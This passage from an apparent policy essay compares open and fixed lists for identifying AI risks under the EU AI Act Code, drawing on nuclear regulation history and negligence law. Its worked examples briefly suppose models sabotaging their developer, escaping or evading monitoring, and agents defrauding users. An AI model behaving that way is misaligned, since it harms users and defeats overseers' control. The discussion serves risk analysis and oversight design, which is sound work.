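4. It adds the four risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever the earlier steps produced. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The first step is broader than a test of foreseeability, because "could" includes risks that nobody would call likely. Signatories must also draw on examples under the five types. Most of these examples, including non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes, come from the third draft's secondary list. The final text adds public mental health and the concentration of power. When compiling the list, signatories must consider serious incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

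This search would identify some harms that California's definition misses. "Major accidents" is one of the examples, so the developer of the household agent would have to consider a faulty update that turns on ten thousand stoves. The fixed entries are also broader than California's. "Cyber offence" includes automated discovery of vulnerabilities and making attacks easier for criminals, so it covers a model that breaks encryption for a human thief.

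The filtering happens mainly in Appendix 1.2, which sets out three "essential characteristics" taken from Article 3(65):

- "The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities".
- "The risk has significant impact on the Union market".
- "Said impact can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

The Code lists six "contributing characteristics" that can strengthen the case for including a risk, but it does not describe them as essential. A risk has at least one of them if it grows with capability, grows with reach, strikes quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate harm.

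Appendix 1.3 serves more to suggest risks than to rule them out. It gives an explicitly incomplete list of capabilities, tendencies and circumstances that could produce a systemic risk, including "discriminatory bias" and the number of people using the model. The final text added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

### Would large-scale discrimination pass?

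Suppose dozens of hiring products across Europe use the same advanced model to rank job applicants, and the model ranks people lower if their letters contain traces of a minority dialect. Discrimination is among the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the provider must put it on the first list. The provider then applies the essential characteristics.

| Essential characteristic | Argument for keeping the risk | Argument for removing it |
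|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Larger models can hold stronger hidden prejudices, and employers may let only the best models rank people unaided | Older models and simple scoring formulas discriminate too |
| Significant impact on the Union market | The model affects millions of applicants and a right that EU law protects | The effect is small if few employers follow the rankings |
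| Can spread across the value chain | Every product built on the model can inherit the bias | Some firms may detect and correct it |

On these facts the risk easily has the second and third characteristics, so everything depends on the first.

CDT cites research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. This supports inclusion but may not be enough to justify it. The Code treats growth with capability as a contributing characteristic, which implies that a risk must do more than grow with capability to be "specific" to advanced capabilities.

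A very strict reading would exclude too much, however. Criminals attacked computer networks long before advanced AI existed, so cyber offence might fail the same test if the drafters had not named it. A more workable reading is that a risk counts as specific if its present form or scale depends on what the most advanced models can do. The hiring model's prejudice would count if it were too subtle for the checks that catch bias in weaker models, but not if any model trained on the same letters would rank the applicants the same way.

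A provider can find out which is true by testing its model against weaker ones. But the Code does not state this reading, and a provider that chose the strict reading could remove discrimination from its list without doing this test.

Oddly, a provider that removes the risk from its list could later have to report a harm that it had decided it need not study. If it learns that its model led to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, it must normally report the breach within 15 days. The provider would at least have to consider the incident in its next search for risks, because Measure 2.1 requires signatories to consider serious incidents.

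### Looking ahead of the data

The Code also relies on the precautionary principle in EU law, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify inaction. Its recitals give the principle most weight where the scientific data on a systemic risk are still too sparse or poor to assess it fully. Signatories accept that they should therefore extrapolate from current adoption rates and the direction of research when they identify risks.

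For example, a provider might find little evidence today that emotional dependence on its model causes harm, when few people use it as a companion. If use is doubling every few months, the provider should consider what would happen at ten or a hundred times the present scale. The 1986 environmental rule also let American agencies use theoretical methods, but they had to show credible scientific support for the possibility of a catastrophe. The Code's drafters put more weight on where a trend is heading.

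The principle has limited force here. It appears only in a recital, which does not specify how weak the evidence for a risk may be. The principle also does not change the essential characteristics, so a provider could forecast rapid growth in a harm and still conclude that the harm is not specific to advanced capabilities.

An open list also depends on someone watching for new risks. The Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release and to gather information from beyond their own models, for which it suggests methods such as literature reviews and expert interviews. In 2025 the chairs warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan developments at the frontier. They recommended creating a foresight unit and updating the Code about every two years.

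### Article 9 and a minimum list

Article 9 of the AI Act sets a second open duty, which is to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of high-risk systems. These risks need not be specific to advanced capabilities. The hiring software in the example above would fall under this duty even if the model's provider had removed discrimination from its own list.

That protection has not started, because an amending package called the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The drafters had relied partly on these rules when they took discrimination off the Code's fixed list.

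According to CDT, the duty is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. If the prejudice lies in a model that the hiring firm bought from another company, the firm may have little power to remove it. The firm could test for the prejudice and warn employers, but the draft of the Code that CDT examined would leave it with little information about the model's training data.

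Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, tried to identify the risks named in the high-risk rules. They split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 statements, then removed permissions, duties on public bodies and passages that imposed no duty of their own, which left 87 requirements. Four AI specialists sorted these by whether each mainly addressed a risk specific to AI, a management process or a document.

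Only 27 of the 87 requirements addressed an AI risk directly, while 40 concerned processes and 20 concerned documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9 concerned processes, so the researchers conclude that legislators deliberately left providers to identify the risks.

They still drew a list of 40 "risk sources" from the wording of the other articles. Many concern data, such as inaccurate labels or unrepresentative samples. Others concern a system's users, such as automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. The rest are technical, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. The list covers causes of harm rather than the harms themselves, so it would include "inaccurate data labels" but not "a qualified applicant is rejected".

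Schnitzer and colleagues call the list a minimum and warn against using it as a "compliance checklist", because Article 9 requires providers to look further. They note that the rules do not explicitly address emergent behaviour (abilities or habits that nobody designed) or distribution shift (when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training data). A provider could therefore check all 40 items on the list and still miss both.

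The list is provisional. The raters worked at the same institution, and people with legal training might have produced a different list. The raters agreed least about which requirements addressed an AI risk. Their agreement there was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is just enough to count as "substantial" by the usual convention.

### A looser test for online platforms

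The Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty without the most contested condition. Very large platforms must assess "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, elections, public health and other interests. The wording omits "reasonably", and nobody has to show that a harm comes from an especially advanced technology. In their letter, the negotiators cited this law as the model for the AI Act.

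Its early results are less encouraging. The duty was broad enough to cover harms caused by platforms' own design, including their algorithms, as well as harms caused by their users. But CDT points to an initial analysis of the first round of risk reports, which found that platforms had concentrated on the harms caused by users and neglected those caused by design.

### Enforcement since August 2026

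The obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate providers, order changes and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can also obtain access to a model to evaluate it, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the American law firm WSGR. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

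The Commission did most of its known work on risk identification before that date. During the first year, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" on how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission also runs a taskforce of the Code's signatories. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which members discussed harmful manipulation, one of the four fixed risks, and combining companies' forecasts of when models might reach dangerous levels of capability.

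These talks may well improve the companies' work, but they do not settle what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means. A formal decision that a provider had wrongly left out a risk would do much more to clarify this because every other provider could read it, though four months is a short time to expect one.

### Endless, or only paperwork

Opponents of the open list say that a company that takes the duty seriously can never finish the list, because a general-purpose model can contribute to almost any harm. They also say that a less serious company can write a long document that mentions every harm without changing anything it does.

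The first complaint has a fair answer in the Code. A signatory has to follow a defined process using five types of risk, a set of examples and three essential characteristics, and the depth of the work should be proportionate to the risk. That is a lot of work, but a team can complete it before a release and repeat it when something changes. At least for now, the duty also falls on a few companies with large budgets.

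But a provider can use the same characteristics that make the search finite to exclude whole classes of harm, which supporters of a broad list set out to prevent. A strict reading of the first characteristic may leave little beyond the four fixed risks, while dropping it would extend the search to every large-scale harm to which a model contributes. The moderate reading suggested for the hiring model would keep the search manageable, but the Commission would have to adopt and enforce it.

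The complaint about paperwork has more evidence behind it. The platforms' first reports under the Digital Services Act show that companies can carry out a broad duty selectively. More than two thirds of the requirements that Schnitzer and colleagues counted concern processes or documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Code's four fixed risks. If companies started adding a fifth risk, that would be a good sign that the open search is working.

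Supporters of a broad list can reply that a short list produces paperwork too, and that documents are useful if a regulator reads them. Signatories must record the key decisions in their risk assessment, and the AI Office can ask for that record. An official could then see that a provider had considered discrimination, and whether it had compared its model with weaker ones before removing the risk from its list.

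That depends on having enough officials. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Outsiders could do some of this checking, but they see much less, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It would help if providers also published a sentence or two on each example in Appendix 1.1 that they decided to leave out. This would take little work, and researchers who had found hidden prejudice in a model could then challenge a provider that had called discrimination irrelevant.

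## The case against letting any list decide the mitigation

If the provider of the hiring model keeps discrimination on its list, it could still retrain the model, warn employers, refuse to sell to recruiters, or decide that the harm is small enough to accept. Listing the harm gives the provider no reason to prefer one of these options. People who object to letting lists decide the mitigation think this is true of every entry, so even with a complete list, written with perfect foresight, a developer would not know what to do.

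Critics object to laws and policies that let a place on the list determine how much anyone does about a risk, and to reviewers who judge the entries one at a time, but few object to lists altogether.

### From an entry to a safeguard

Under Commitments 2 to 5 of the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory that has identified its risks must develop scenarios, estimate the risks and test whether they are acceptable before it chooses safeguards. In the encryption case, the risk on the list would be "cyber offence".

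In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, the Code requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and leaves their number and detail to the signatory. In one scenario, a gang pays for access to the model and asks it for help robbing a bank. In another, a foreign intelligence service steals the model and runs it on its own computers. Customer identity checks would hinder the gang but not the intelligence service, which never becomes a customer. A developer that writes only the first scenario may conclude that identity checks are enough.

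Next, the signatory estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, using numbers, words such as "moderate", or a position on a grid. With no record of past attacks, an analyst has to build the estimate from parts. The analyst might assume that 200 gangs could get access in a year, 5% of them try, 10% of those get past the model's refusals, and 2% of those succeed in a large theft. That makes one theft in 50 years. A colleague who thinks each percentage should be three times as high will expect more than one theft every two years, and neither has any data to settle the disagreement. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that analysts may have to rely on expert judgment where history is missing, but add that researchers have hardly explored how well this works for frontier AI.

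The signatory then compares the estimate with an acceptance criterion that it has written and justified itself. In other industries, a regulator often sets the figure. In American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The Code has no such figures. It requires a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that somebody gets around, but the signatory decides how wide the margin should be. A developer might tolerate one national-scale theft in 50 years even if a central bank would not.

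Finally, the safeguards must be "appropriate" and robust enough to withstand people trying to defeat them. The Code gives examples, from filtering the training data to admitting only vetted users, but requires none of them in particular. The developer therefore needs evidence that the safeguards it picks will work, and this evidence is scarce. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers in older industries know the limits of their controls from long experience, while many AI controls have no comparable record. They cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. They also report that "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, often only suppresses it, so a determined user can bring it back.

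If the risk is still unacceptable, the signatory must hold the model back or add safeguards, and then start again from risk identification. Before release, it must also give the AI Office a detailed justification and state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would fail. Here the phrase applies to a justification instead of a harm. For instance, a justification that depends on the developer vetting its customers would fail if someone stole the model.

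Two honest developers could choose different safeguards for the same entry on the list, which reasonably worries people who want to compare companies. But a legislator who writes the safeguard into the list has to make the same judgments earlier, without having seen the model.

### Five risks and one safeguard

Judging a list one entry at a time can give the wrong answer even when every estimate is right. Suppose a developer has five risks on its register. For $3 million a year, it could hire a team to watch its agents around the clock and suspend any that misbehave. This would halve the chance of each harm.

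| Listed risk | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss now | Expected loss with the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by AI-assisted codebreaking | 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion | $2 million | $1 million |
| Release of a biological weapon made with a model's help | 1 in 10,000 | $20 billion | $2 million | $1 million |
| Sabotage of the developer's own systems by a model | 1 in 500 | $1 billion | $2 million | $1 million |
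| Fraud by agents against their users | 1 in 10 | $20 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Fires after a faulty update to household agents | 1 in 50 | $100 million | $2 million | $1 million |

Under a common test, which is also the idea behind the Hand formula, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. A reviewer who applies this test to each of the five rows separately never requires the team, because it costs $3 million and prevents only $1 million of expected loss in each row. Looking at the whole table, the reviewer would see that the team prevents $5 million of expected loss in total, and would require it.

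Many AI safeguards are like this, including monitoring, protection against theft of the model, and the ability to shut an agent down quickly. The row-by-row mistake is also easy to make in a company where a different manager is responsible for each risk. Each manager correctly reports that the team would not pay for itself on that risk alone, so nobody hires it.

Adding up the savings also counts the same loss twice when a single incident would appear in two rows, as when a gang uses one model for both fraud and codebreaking. To avoid this, the reviewer has to know how the harms happen, which the list alone doesn't show.

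The opposite mistake is to hire the team once and then cite it in all five rows as the reason each risk is acceptable. The register will list five risks of $1 million each, without showing that they would all go back to $2 million at once if a model learned to evade the team.

### Two acceptable risks that are unacceptable together

Suppose the company accepts any risk with an expected loss below $1 million a year. One risk on its list is that a model escapes its monitoring. The chance is 1 in 20 a year, and an escape by itself costs $2 million in investigation and repairs, so the expected loss is $100,000. Another is that somebody uses the model to attack a payment system. The chance is 1 in 10 a year, but monitoring stops the attack after $5 million of losses, so the expected loss is $500,000. The company accepts both risks because each is below the limit.

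If an escape and an attack happen together, nothing cuts the attack short, and it costs $2 billion. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both in one year is 1 in 200, so the expected loss is $10 million, ten times the limit. They are probably related, because an attacker has good reason to get the model out of its monitoring first. If every escape came with an attack, the expected loss would be $100 million.

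The developer can and should add "attack by an unmonitored model" as a new entry. But a list of 40 items, like the one Schnitzer and colleagues drew from the AI Act, contains 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, and no team will estimate them all.

The Code deals with this in principle by requiring that "the overall systemic risk" be acceptable as well as each risk on the list, but it doesn't explain how to work out the total. Ziosi and colleagues find that in their own frameworks, developers mostly decide whether each risk is acceptable separately, and the criteria for the total are unstated or missing. They also doubt that methods from other industries will transfer easily, since it is hard to add deaths from a weapon to losses of privacy.

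Risk can also build up across releases if a developer compares each model only with the one before. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% would each pass review, but together they would raise it by 63%. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

### What a capability threshold leaves out

Most frontier developers choose safeguards by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. They do not first estimate the probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because the safeguards aren't tied to a concrete way harm could happen.

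*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that the AI evaluation group METR based mainly on the Code. Under it, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must then check the identities of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse, protect the model from theft and train it to refuse harmful requests. These measures are sensible, but the threshold doesn't show how many attacks would follow or how much damage they would do, so nobody can use it to work out whether identity checks are too little or too much. METR itself warns that the safeguards "may not actually be sufficient for their risk tier".

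The risk from a model depends not only on its capability but also on who can use it, how many of them mean harm, and how well their targets are defended. Once banks have moved to newer encryption, for example, a codebreaking model could do much less damage, yet a threshold based on its test score would still require the same safeguards. Conversely, if a developer drops its prices and gains a hundred times as many users, the risk may rise a great deal while the score stays the same.

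Thresholds also work badly for harms that do not depend on a model being highly skilled, such as discrimination against job applicants.

The best defence of thresholds is that a developer can measure a model's abilities before release, but can't count the criminals who will want to use the model. The Code requires measurable tiers based on capabilities for its four fixed risks. Ziosi and colleagues do not propose abandoning thresholds, and point to recent work that links them to scenarios and numerical estimates of risk. A threshold is a good way to decide when to produce those scenarios and estimates, but many companies use it instead of producing them.

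### Class 9

For most of the 1970s, American nuclear regulators used a list to decide which accidents mattered. In December 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission proposed sorting reactor accidents into nine classes for environmental reviews. Class 1 covered trivial accidents, and Class 6 covered refuelling accidents, such as dropping a bundle of fuel. Class 8 covered "design-basis" accidents, which engineers had designed the plant's safety systems to withstand, such as the loss of cooling water through a broken pipe. Class 9 covered anything worse, in which several protections failed one after another.

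A company applying to build a reactor had to evaluate Classes 2 to 8, but it could skip Class 1 because the harm was trivial and Class 9 because the probability was so small. The Atomic Energy Commission was confident of that small probability because of "defence in depth", the practice of putting several barriers between a hazard and the public so that a single failure does no harm. In effect, the regulator treated the barriers as a reason not to examine what would happen if they all failed.

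Members of the public objected that the proposal came with no analysis showing that Class 9 accidents were rare enough to ignore. The regulator never finalized the rule, but its staff followed it anyway. They needed only about one working day to write the accident section of each impact statement, according to Denton's *Accident Considerations Under NEPA*, a draft paper for the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975.

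The case that tested the scheme concerned two reactors about 17 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina. A local group argued that the review had not properly considered a Class 9 accident. An official report from 1957 had estimated that such an accident could kill up to 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, even at a reactor one-seventh the size. Experts who were willing to estimate the probability had put it between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. At $7 billion an accident, the expected loss per reactor is between $7 and $70,000 a year, and the two ends of that range would justify very different safeguards.

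In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. the United States of America* (1975), the D.C. Circuit upheld the licence. It said that the group had confused damage with risk, and that an event can be so improbable that it is "almost totally unworthy of consideration". The ruling is narrower than it sounds, because the impact statement had mentioned Class 9 accidents in a general paragraph and the group had not disputed that they were unlikely.

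Later that year the government published the final version of its Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed study of what could melt a reactor's core. According to the study, Class 9 accidents, the part of the list that the regulators had exempted, accounted for most of the total accident risk. Even so, the same court upheld the exemption again on 26 December 1978, in a Florida case reported in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hodder v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979).

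### Two valves at Three Mile Island

Three months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted, but little radiation got out.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* criticised how regulators had used categories. Regulators required applicants to analyse only accidents with a single failure, and this one had several. Equipment labelled "safety-related" had to meet strict standards, while other equipment largely escaped review. Neither the relief valve nor the second valve behind it, which could block the flow, had the label, because the presence of each was taken as a reason not to label the other.

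The list also affected what information operators had. In 1975 the NRC had considered requiring more instruments to help diagnose accidents. The industry opposed this, partly because it thought the instruments would be useful only in Class 9 accidents and so went beyond the design basis. On the day of the accident, the control room could not display the full range of core temperatures, which added to the confusion. People in the industry had come to treat the category as the limit of their job, even though leaving a harm out of environmental paperwork does not mean that operators can do without temperature readings. The Kemeny Commission found that the regulators' categories had led companies to equate compliance with safety.

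The list was not solely to blame. Pigford, a member of the Kemeny Commission, pointed out in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that engineers had already analysed and predicted this type of accident. NRC inspectors concluded that the operators could have prevented it by following their procedures, although the commission thought those procedures misleading. A better list might not have helped operators who did not recognise which type of accident was happening.

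The Kemeny Commission's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* proposed replacing the either/or label with a system of priorities based on how much each component matters to the safety of the whole plant.

Denton gave the commissioners four options for the accident classes: keep them, redraw the line between Classes 8 and 9, drop the classes and assess each plant's risks individually, or write one general study for all plants. He rejected redrawing the line because his staff could not yet say where to put it. The commissioners chose to drop the classes. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1980) required each review to give roughly equal attention to the probability of a release and to its consequences, and to include accidents that melt the core. The accidents it covered were "not limited to those that can reasonably be expected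 to occur".

The NRC added that it expected the new reviews to reach much the same conclusions as the old ones. Two commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, refused to support that sentence because they thought it was inconsistent with a fair reappraisal.

Describing a severe accident did not oblige anybody to prevent it. When the NRC reviewed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, it discussed severe accidents but declined to consider design changes that would reduce their harm. It relied partly on a policy statement that existing designs were safe enough. In 1989, nine years after Class 9 (severe) accidents had gone back on the list, a federal appeals court held that this was not adequate, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*.

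### Fukushima and the limits of the design basis

After the classes were dropped from environmental reviews, American plants still had to be engineered to withstand a defined set of events, called the design basis. For natural disasters, designers started from the most severe event in the historical record for the site and added a margin for the record's gaps, as Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the “Design-Basis Event”* (2012) explains.

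Japanese engineers had also designed the Fukushima plant to withstand a tsunami, but in March 2011 a much larger one flooded it and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. Power Magazine, reporting on a study by the US National Academy of Sciences, notes that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were all outside the design basis. This is partly true by definition, since a plant that performs as designed will survive everything on the list, but it still shows that most of the harm came from events the list had left out.

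An NRC task force reviewed American plants that summer. It thought the existing rules had dealt with many problems but called the result a "patchwork", according to World Nuclear News' *Task force reports on US plant safety*. Some of its proposals would improve the list, such as having plants recheck their flood and earthquake assumptions every ten years, which The Day described in *NRC task force recommends steps to avoid a Fukushima type disaster* (2011). Other proposals did not depend on the list being right. The task force wanted plants to cope better with a total loss of power, even after a disaster larger than anybody had planned for. In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to prepare for this, and they bought portable pumps and generators, which are useful even if no one foresaw the cause.

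The task force's most ambitious proposal made less progress. It would have created a single framework to cover events beyond the design basis and to balance defence in depth against estimates of risk, according to NRC slides (2014). The staff turned this into three projects. The commissioners refused to go ahead with two of them and told the staff to reconsider both as part of other work, according to Kearney's *The NRC’s Regulatory Framework (Recommendation 1)* (2017). Regulators seem to find it easier to require a particular generator than to change how they decide how much mitigation is enough.

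### Safety cases, whole systems and general precautions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In the encryption example, the main claim might be that the developer can safely offer the model to banks' security teams for six months. That claim would rest on narrower ones, each needing evidence, such as that outsiders cannot get access, thieves cannot steal the model, and monitoring will catch a dishonest bank employee. If three claims depend on the same monitoring team, a reader can see that more easily in a safety case than in a register.

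Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use safety cases for some risks. METR's template requires one before a developer internally deploys a model that can do substantial AI research. The developer has to show that the model will not sabotage the company or accelerate AI progress unsafely, and both a governance board and an outside organisation should approve the argument.

Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and that the method becomes less valuable when risks are numerous, vague or hard to model. A safety case also can't rule out a hazard that its writers never considered, so a polished one may give false confidence.

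System-level hazard analysis is a way of finding some of those hazards. In a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, they ask how it could cause harm. Take the command to suspend an agent:

- Nobody gives it when the agent is attacking a bank.
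- Somebody gives it when the agent is halfway through rescheduling a hospital's operations.
- It arrives ten minutes after the money has gone.
- An engineer lifts the suspension before anybody has found the cause.

All of these can happen without any component breaking. An analyst looking only for parts that might fail would probably miss the second one, in which the safeguard works perfectly and hurts a patient. An older method, the hazard and operability study, similarly applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. Both methods help with the problem of pairs, because they direct attention to connections that exist rather than to every possible combination. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that the classical techniques suit systems with clear boundaries, and a general-purpose model that millions of people use for everything from cooking to accounting has hardly any.

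General precautions need less foresight. ISO/IEC Guide 51 puts safe design first, guards second and warnings last, because guards can fail and people ignore warnings. For the household agent, the safest design would give it no control over the stove, the guard would be a cut-off timer, and the warning would be a line in the manual. The first two work against causes that nobody has listed. Developers can apply the same idea by giving agents only the access they need, releasing models to a few users before everyone, and keeping the ability to withdraw them. (Strict liability would give them a reason to do so without any list.)

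Deciding how many general precautions to take is harder. Planners for climate and disaster risks sometimes use robust decision making, in which they test each option against many possible futures and favour the options that do reasonably well in most of them. Its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

### The reply that everyone starts with a list

Defenders of lists answer that all of these methods depend on lists too. A developer that has never thought of codebreaking will write a safety case that omits it. Leveson's method begins with a list of losses and ends with a list of unsafe commands. Even the portable generators were sent to nuclear plants because somebody had written down "loss of power" as a hazard, and they would not protect against a dishonest operator.

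This is correct, and most critics of lists would accept it. They answer that the other methods use the list as a starting point and can work with much more general entries. A team that plans for "loss of power from any cause," for example, does not have to predict the height of a wave. This argument resembles the negligence scholars' argument about general kinds of harm, and it has the same weakness when an entry is too broad.

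A more troublesome reply from defenders of lists is that the company that wants to release the model will usually be the one making these judgments. The Kemeny Commission found that nuclear inspectors depended heavily on the industry's own records. An inspector can at least check whether the safeguards on a fixed list are there, which is much easier than checking a 60-page argument that the whole system is acceptably safe, particularly for an office with few staff.

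Companies dislike open-ended duties. In 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the term ALARA from its regulations. The term refers to the principle that operators should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said he wanted to move away from an expectation "that's open ended", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*.

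A regulator could address both complaints by setting minimum safeguards for the listed risks and also requiring an argument about the whole system. The minimum would be easy to check, and a company could not use it as proof that it had done enough. The Code already partly does this, with four fixed risks and a separate test for the overall risk. But it lets the developer choose the safeguards and the method of adding up the risks, so an official who doubted a company's total would have no agreed way to check it.

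## How unlikely a catastrophe can be and still count as foreseeable

Someone has to decide which improbable risks count toward a company's total before an official can check it. Some people want a cut-off, a probability below which a developer may ignore a harm however bad it would be. Others think a severe enough harm deserves attention at almost any probability, and that a cut-off would exclude the catastrophes that worry legislators most.

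### The Hand formula

The best-known way of weighing severity against probability comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. In January 1944 a row of barges broke loose, and one, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in the barge. It sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the company in charge of the barge had been careless to leave it unattended.

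Hand reasoned that the company's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A company that omits a precaution is careless if B < PL. Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbor, and that an attendant can't be expected to stay aboard all the time. He concluded that in a busy wartime harbor the company should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours.

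Suppose that a safeguard would cost a developer $20 million a year and remove a risk completely.

| Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss (P × L) | Does the formula require the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | No |
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 million | No |

The safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of a $1 billion loss exceeds 2%, or if the chance of a $100 billion loss exceeds 1 in 5,000. Severity makes up for low probability only in proportion, so in the last row the safeguard is again not worth its cost.

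The formula treats the risks in the top and bottom rows as equally serious. Many people would not, since a country can absorb a hundred separate losses of $1 billion more easily than a single loss of $100 billion. Someone who holds this view can count the larger loss at more than its dollar amount, and the safeguard might then pass.

Hand was deciding whether to take a precaution, not whether to put a risk on a list, and listing costs much less. Suppose it costs $50,000 to study the $100 billion risk, and there is a 1-in-10 chance that the study leads to a nearly free precaution that removes it. The study is worth doing if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 200,000, which is one-fortieth of the chance that would justify the $20 million safeguard. Someone who accepts the formula should therefore want a list to include many risks that will turn out to need no expensive mitigation.

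### A cricket ball and an oil slick

English judges tried a probability cut-off and then mostly gave it up. In August 1947 a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground near Manchester, and it struck Bessie Stone, standing in the road outside her house almost 100 yards away. Balls had left the ground about six times in three or four decades without hurting anyone. The House of Lords ruled for the cricket club in *Bolton v Stone* (1951).

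Three of the five judges thought the accident too unlikely to count as reasonably foreseeable. Lord Porter required "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it". Severity is irrelevant under that test, because a judge who finds the accident too improbable never considers how bad the injury would be.

Yet five months earlier the same court had held that severity matters. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles, 2002) describes *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, in which a mechanic lost his only good eye to a flying piece of metal. The Court of Appeal had held that his employer owed him no more care than it owed anyone else, because his disability made an accident more serious but not more likely. All five Law Lords rejected this reasoning, and a majority held that the employer should have given him goggles.

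Lord Reid, one of the judges in *Bolton*, took a position between a pure cut-off and the Hand formula. He thought the accident was readily foreseeable but the risk was so small that a careful person could disregard it. In judging the size of the risk, he would count the seriousness of the injury as well as the chance of it, so his threshold was in effect a level of risk rather than a level of probability. He would not count the difficulty of preventing the injury, because he thought a club that can't play cricket without creating a substantial risk should play somewhere else.

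Lord Reid returned to the subject in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), the second case about the fire in Sydney Harbour. The trial judge had concluded that so remote a fire was not reasonably foreseeable, but Lord Reid disagreed. He held that a real risk is one that a reasonable person in the position of the ship's engineer would not "brush aside as far-fetched", and that a careful person neglects a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of preventing it. The engineer had no such reason, because spilling the oil was an offence and wasted the ship's fuel, and he could easily have stopped it. When a precaution costs nothing (B is zero), any real risk is enough to require it.

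Lord Reid now explained *Bolton* in the same way. A mathematician might have expected a ball to injure someone in that road "once in so many thousand years", and the club could ignore that risk because removing it would have been a burden. He thought the club would have lost if playing cricket had been unlawful.

Legal scholars still argue about how far Lord Reid meant to go. Wright (2008), in *The refreshing SCC*, a post to an email list for tort lawyers, reads him as holding that anyone who creates a substantial risk is usually negligent whatever the cost of avoiding it. Gilles agrees that Lord Reid intended this, but could not find any English judge who had relied on the case for that rule. In practice, English judges often weigh risks against precautions, and some favour precaution when they do. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about a miner killed when the side of an underground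 road fell on him, a judge held that the owner could escape a statutory duty only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the cost of a precaution and the risk.

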